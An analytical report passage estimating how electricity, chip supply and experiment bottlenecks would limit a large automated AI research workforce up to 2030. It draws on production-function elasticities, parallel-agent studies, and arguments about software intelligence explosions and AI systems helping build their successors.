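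Anthropic is already spreading its computing across several sites. Several developers are building five of its planned sites, with 168 to 430 MW of computing equipment each and 1.43 GW in total. Adding 20% for the buildings brings the total to about 1.7 GW, which could support 1.7 million workers at 1 kW each. The largest site could support about 520,000 of them. If that site were a year late, the project would lack 30% of its planned capacity for that year. A training run that needed all 1.43 GW would have to be split across the five sites, which would require a way to train across long distances.

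Epoch AI notes that empty land is no substitute for a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment. Companies that control such sites can develop them at the same time, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for one company to develop them all. According to Epoch AI, large campuses take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, so building several in parallel saves a lot of time. Projects can also avoid places with the longest waits. Of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks, 15 are in Texas and only 7 are in Virginia.

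The advantage over training may not last, because Epoch AI has described how a company could spread a 10 GW training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Researchers' experiments vary in how much computing they need at one site. A test like the NanoGPT speedrun needs one server with eight chips and can run almost anywhere, while a frontier-scale test may need a large part of one campus.

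Using many sites lets a project draw power from several regional grids, so one slow grid connection is less likely to hold up the whole workforce. It doesn't reduce the total power the project needs.

### Power and chips up to 2030

Forecasts for 2030 differ mainly in their growth rates. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 18 GW. This fits well with Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW of capacity at the end of the year. In the IEA's base case, use triples to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030, or 25% growth a year.

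Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects faster growth. The installed capacity of leading AI chips rises 2.3-fold a year, AI energy demand 1.6-fold and the power demand of frontier AI 2.1-fold. If chip capacity grows 2.3-fold and efficiency improves 1.4-fold, energy use grows about 1.6-fold, so these rates describe power keeping pace with chips but don't show that utilities could supply it. The report projects that AI data centres will use 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, and lists both chips and energy as possible bottlenecks.

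| Projection for all AI data centres | Average draw in 2030 | Capacity, if 60 to 80% is in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% of the world's electricity, at 2025 output | 44 GW | 55 to 73 GW |
| IEA base case | 53 GW | 66 to 88 GW |
| 30 GW at the end of 2025, growing 1.6-fold a year | 190 to 250 GW | 315 GW |

The first two projections look too low. OpenAI and Anthropic alone plan to have about 60 GW by 2030, which would leave very little for Google, Meta, SpaceX and everyone in China. Our World in Data notes that some people consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand. The companies' plans could still be too high if deals overlap or are cancelled.

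The last projection may be too high, and it shows why power could become the tighter limit later in the decade. At 1.6-fold growth, the world would have to add almost 120 GW of AI data centres in 2030 alone, four times the total at the end of 2025. Much of their electricity would have to come from power plants that developers have already planned, because newly proposed plants wait so long for a grid connection.

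Epoch AI's views on this have varied. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports its finding that companies could probably get enough chips and money but might run short of power by 2030. On the trend up to 2025, the largest supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW. In a December 2025 article, four Epoch AI researchers argued that power was "less of a bottleneck than you think". Growth in single sites has since sped up. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing every seven months. But Epoch AI expects the largest site now under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, to reach only 2.3 GW in 2028. That is less than twice the size of Colossus 2 today, so a project that needs tens of gigawatts by 2030 will probably have to use many sites.

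Chip supply could slow down too. Epoch AI estimates that companies will be spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026. Once the leading developers have most of the world's AI computing, that spending would have to more than double every year for their computing to quadruple annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Lenders are at least preparing for more spending, with a financing platform meant to support over 20 GW for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic through 2028.

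Even the companies' current plans would support a very large workforce. If OpenAI reached 30 GW and gave 20% of it to AI researchers, they would have 6 GW. That is enough for about 8.6 million researchers at 700 W each, the earlier projection for a researcher that thinks and runs small experiments, or about 118 million at 51 W each, the projection for thinking alone.

Whether such a project runs short of power or chips first depends on how fast chip supply grows. If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027 and 30 GW at the end of 2030, its power grows 1.36-fold a year. With chips becoming 1.4 times as efficient each year, that supports 1.9-fold annual growth in computing. OpenAI will run short of power first if it can increase its stock of chips faster than that, for example at the 2.3-fold rate in *AI in 2030*. Otherwise, it will run short of chips first.

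## Whether more AI researchers would stop helping before power ran out

The leading companies' plans would supply enough electricity for millions of AI researchers by 2030. But if the last million add little because there are too few experiments for them to work on, adding researchers will stop helping a project before it runs out of power.

### Researchers and experiments as two inputs

Economists study this kind of shortage with a production function, a formula that relates output to the amounts of its inputs. Here the output is the pace of research progress. The inputs are research labour (L), which can come from people or AI workers, and computing for experiments (K). The usual formula is the constant elasticity of substitution function:

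Output = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets how much each input matters, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding workers to a fixed supply of experiments cannot raise output past a certain limit.

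With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, for example, the formula simplifies to 2KL ÷ (K + L). A project that starts with one unit of each input has an output of 1. Ten times as many workers raise it to 1.82, and a thousand times as many raise it to 1.998. If the project grows from 1,000 workers to a million at 1 kW each, the first 9 MW of extra power accounts for about four-fifths of the gain, and the other 990 MW accounts for the rest.

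| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the workers | With 1,000 times the workers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites economists' estimates that correspond to elasticities from about 0.45 to 0.87. Researchers at Epoch AI, who think computing could be a serious bottleneck, pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. An elasticity of 0.7 would limit AI software progress to about six times today's pace.

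A growing project may never get close to the higher ceilings, though. At an elasticity of 0.91, output can rise at most about a thousandfold, but a thousand times as many workers raise it only 18-fold. Even with no ceiling, the same increase in workers raises output only 32-fold.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The more easily a company can replace people with computing, the more computing it will buy per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio won't change.

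The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages was associated with about 2.6% more research computing per employee.

However, this treats a unit of computing as equally useful however large the models researchers are trying to improve. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version instead counts near-frontier experiments by dividing a company's research computing by the computing it uses for training, so the same research computing allows fewer experiments as models grow. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

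The two versions give different results because the price of computing fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing rather than wages. If computing is what researchers need, companies bought more of it as it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, companies spent more on them as they got more expensive, which suggests they had no good replacement for them.

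Whitfill and Wu don't firmly choose between the two estimates. The baseline has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely.

The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption. Epoch AI's later evidence suggests that exploration takes more computing than final training runs. If the true ratio was different but constant, the elasticity would be unaffected, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The headcounts also mix researchers with other staff.

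The study is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for either number. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, a large AI workforce could keep making progress with a fixed supply of computing. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, most of that workforce would be waiting for chips.

### Losses from working in parallel

Even when they can run plenty of experiments, a thousand researchers don't make progress a thousand times as fast as one. They duplicate work, spend time coordinating and wait for one another's results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this "stepping on toes", a term from economics, and represents it with an exponent below 1 on research effort.

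If effective effort grows as the number of workers to the power 0.4, a thousand times as many workers provide only about 16 times the effort. A project that increased the power used to run its AI researchers from 1 MW to 1 GW would then use 63 times as much electricity per unit of effective effort. An exponent of 0.4 is a pessimistic assumption. With an exponent of 0.7, the same growth provides about 126 times the effort and uses eight times as much electricity per unit.

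Whitfill and Wu's formula applies the exponent to the combined output of labour and experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra workers can at most double that output, and an exponent of 0.4 reduces the doubling to a factor of 1.3.

A project can avoid some of this loss by running fewer, faster workers. Dean's 1,000 fast copies think 30 times as fast as the 440,000 slow copies that the same chips could run, but together they produce only a fifteenth as much text. If effective effort is proportional to speed and to the number of copies raised to the power 0.4, the fast copies still provide 2.6 times as much effective effort for the same electricity. They provide more whenever the exponent is below about 0.56. This assumes that they can use their speed, which they can't if they spend most of their time waiting for training runs.

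Tests of present-day agents show similar losses on a small scale. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working independently achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from about 100, depending on the task. If each agent uses the same amount of electricity, the last 80% of the electricity produced only 6 to 40% of the gain. Gains levelled off more slowly for agents working in teams. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the teams' score by 1.27%, compared with 0.64% for independent agents. The best arrangement of 100 agents was several medium-sized teams, rather than one large team or 100 separate agents.

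Some tasks gain nothing from even a few extra agents. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four parallel agents with one. The four did 21% better on a programming contest problem but no better on nanochat-autoresearch, where agents try to improve the training of a small language model. The second task is closer to an automated researcher's job. Agents also slowed down as their sessions grew longer, even when they could communicate. On another problem, a team whose agents periodically cleared their sessions finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. Clearing sessions also saves electricity, so a project could get better results with less power before adding any workers.

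How much agents gain from extra experiment chips depends on how they share results. *AIRA_2* (2026) gave a research agent system eight GPUs instead of one, and the system achieved more per GPU-hour and finished sooner. It kept a population of solutions and built new ones from the best of them. A comparison system that produced unrelated solutions from scratch used its eight GPUs much less effectively.

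*AutoScientists* (2026) recommends, based on similar tests, running just enough agents to occupy the available experiment computing. In its own tests, four GPUs made each experiment only 2.18 times as fast as one did. Training took just a few minutes per experiment, and much of the remaining time went to the agents' reasoning, which extra GPUs didn't shorten. For small experiments like these, reasoning can still be slower than training, so more or faster agents can help.

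### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine a fully automated company in which 30 AI copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in research labour. In the scenario, computing for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate, and the company has extra computing to run the copies.

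Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said a lack of computing power was already holding back experiments and had created a backlog. Their estimates of the overall effect ranged from 2 to 20 times the usual pace of progress, though they stressed their uncertainty. With 900 times the labour, a 20-fold gain corresponds to an exponent of 0.44 and a twofold gain to an exponent of 0.1.

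A project could probably power this scenario today. Increasing OpenAI's roughly 500 core researchers 900-fold would give 450,000 human-equivalent workers, who would need 450 MW at 1 kW each. That is about half the power of OpenAI's research computing in 2025. The copies would need more than this because running them so fast requires small batches. But if these researchers are right, the gains from extra workers would already be much smaller at a scale that leading companies can power.

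They disagreed about whether better workers could get around the constraint. One thought that many people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so workers who picked more of those could gain a lot. Several expected AI to help most with small experiments, where writing the code often takes more time than running it.

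But results from small experiments don't always hold for larger models. Training on human ratings of a model's answers, for example, works well for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A workforce that tested this method only on small models might have discarded it.

Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. The interviewees were also guessing about a situation nobody had experienced, two years before agents took over much of the coding at their companies.

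### The case for growth on fixed hardware

The main argument that more AI researchers would keep helping until power ran out is that they can improve the software they run on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets AI labour equal to computing multiplied by efficiency. If the researchers double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many of them, each using half the power. The larger workforce can then look for the next improvement.

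Better software speeds up research, but improvements also become harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the two effects using r, the number of times software capability doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last (63% as long when r is 3), and they call the result a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each doubling takes more time (35% longer when r is 0.7).

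In computer vision, where the data are best, Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson put r for AI software as a whole at roughly 1 to 4, because historical measures of efficiency miss some kinds of improvement. Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research.

These figures come from years in which computing was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a project whose hardware stays fixed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a reply to their argument, makes a larger reduction. If computing has a two-thirds weight in research and labour has one third, the return to labour alone falls by a factor of three. That would lower the original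 range of 1 to 4 to between 0.3 and 1.3, mostly below 1, where progress slows.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than economists find in other industries. Most estimates measure what happens within a year or so, when the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, and the elasticity seems to be closer to 1. AI workers might reorganise this way in days or weeks.

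The estimates also consider only an increase in the number of workers, but AI workers would be getting better too. Better researchers could find flaws before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and choose questions whose answers matter more. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times faster. If effort grows as the number of workers to the power 0.4, a project would need about 88 times as many ordinary workers, and 88 times the thinking power, to match that sixfold gain.

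More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing needed for experiments. If a training run takes half the computing, a project can do twice as many on the same chips and electricity. This undermines the assumption that experiments are a fixed input, but only for models of a given ability. If the project uses the freed computing to build larger models and has to test ideas on them, the number of useful experiments may not grow.

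Forethought responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down, however. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, because with such a low elasticity even a large increase in researchers couldn't have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, since the number of AI researchers also grew very quickly over that period.

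Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would let a workforce grow many times over before the bottleneck became severe. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could increase at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson put the chance of an accelerating software explosion at 30 to 60%, under a looser definition that requires no particular amount of progress.

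Training time is a separate obstacle that extra workers or power may do little to remove. If every new generation of AI researchers needs a two-month training run, the workforce can't improve faster than that, however many ideas it has. Eth and Davidson reply that researchers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If each run took 75% as long as the previous one, any number of generations would fit into eight months. At 90%, they would fit into 20 months. But the project can't also use those gains for a better model or a larger workforce.

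### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI's September report calls computing "another gating factor" for progress, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The company also warned that the overall pace of research would probably rise more slowly than measures such as the amount of code its researchers write. As agents take over the easier work, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of people's time and slow the rest.

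One of those tasks seems to be deciding what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. The argument that better researchers will choose better experiments is therefore about work that AI had barely begun to do at OpenAI by August. But agents had eased other bottlenecks. Fewer researchers were asking other teams for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

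Google's evidence from the autumn is mixed. In October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating parts of the process, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score on its internal index of AI capabilities to more computing and organisational investment.

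Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu credited it with better models and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He did not claim that the process could run on its own.

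Both statements could be true. AI can contribute a lot to a project without speeding it up much, particularly if improvements are getting harder to find and the project needs the help to maintain its pace. The October finding might also have been out of date by the time of the interview, since three of the four models came out after Argon. But a quick series of releases is weak evidence of faster research, because the models made different trade-offs between speed and depth and may have shared much of their underlying work.

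The October finding deserves somewhat more weight because it came from a formal assessment, whereas the reported remarks include no measure of the speed-up. Neither source is neutral, however, because the company would face awkward questions about its safeguards if its safety report found a large acceleration, and a chief executive has reason to present the company as moving fast.

This evidence doesn't establish the elasticity, because both companies' computing grew while their agents improved. Researchers could test it directly by randomly assigning different amounts of computing to similar teams and comparing their progress, as the reply to Eth and Davidson proposes. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing as mixed. They conclude that the productivity gains from automation had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems were probably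 getting close.

### What each view means for electricity

If experiments and labour are complements, a project that has run out of useful work for new AI researchers may still need much more power. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a thousand workers for every unit of experiments, adding workers barely raises output, but doubling the experiment computing almost doubles it. The project would therefore use new electricity for experiments. If each researcher needed as much research computing as OpenAI's core staff had in 2025, a gigawatt would support only about 540 researchers.

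The elasticity also determines how a project divides its power when thinking needs less of it. Suppose a project has 1 GW, and the best split is half for thinking and half for experiments. If each worker needs 1 kW for thinking, the project runs 500,000 workers. Better software then cuts thinking power to 250 W per worker but doesn't change the electricity needed for an experiment. The table shows the new split that produces the most research from the same gigawatt, using the production function without losses from parallel work.

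| Elasticity | Power for thinking | Power for experiments | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate) | 200 MW | 800 MW | 0.8 million |
| 0.5 | 333 MW | 667 MW | 1.3 million |
| 1 | 500 MW | 500 MW | 2 million |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate) | 900 MW | 100 MW | 3.6 million |

At the low end, the project uses most of the savings to run more experiments, and its workforce grows by only 60%. At the high end, it takes power away from experiments to run seven times as many workers. Forecasts that divide a company's power by the power one worker uses for thinking implicitly assume an even more extreme case than the last row, with no power left for experiments.

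If software gains can sustain themselves, the workforce can grow for a time without more electricity. Suppose a project uses 1 GW to run a million workers at 1 kW each, and the first doubling in software efficiency takes a month, which is Eth and Davidson's illustrative figure. After five doublings, the same gigawatt would run 32 million workers at 31 W each (0.75 kWh per workday). That would take about ten weeks with r at 3, and about ten months with r at 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last. Even in the slower case, the workforce could grow faster than anyone could build a large power plant.

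This calculation counts every software gain as a saving in electricity, although a project would use some gains to make its researchers more capable. It also assumes that all 32 million researchers could do useful work. If effective effort grows with the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.4, 32 million would provide only four times as much as the first million. Once the software gains slowed, the project would again need more chips and power to keep growing.
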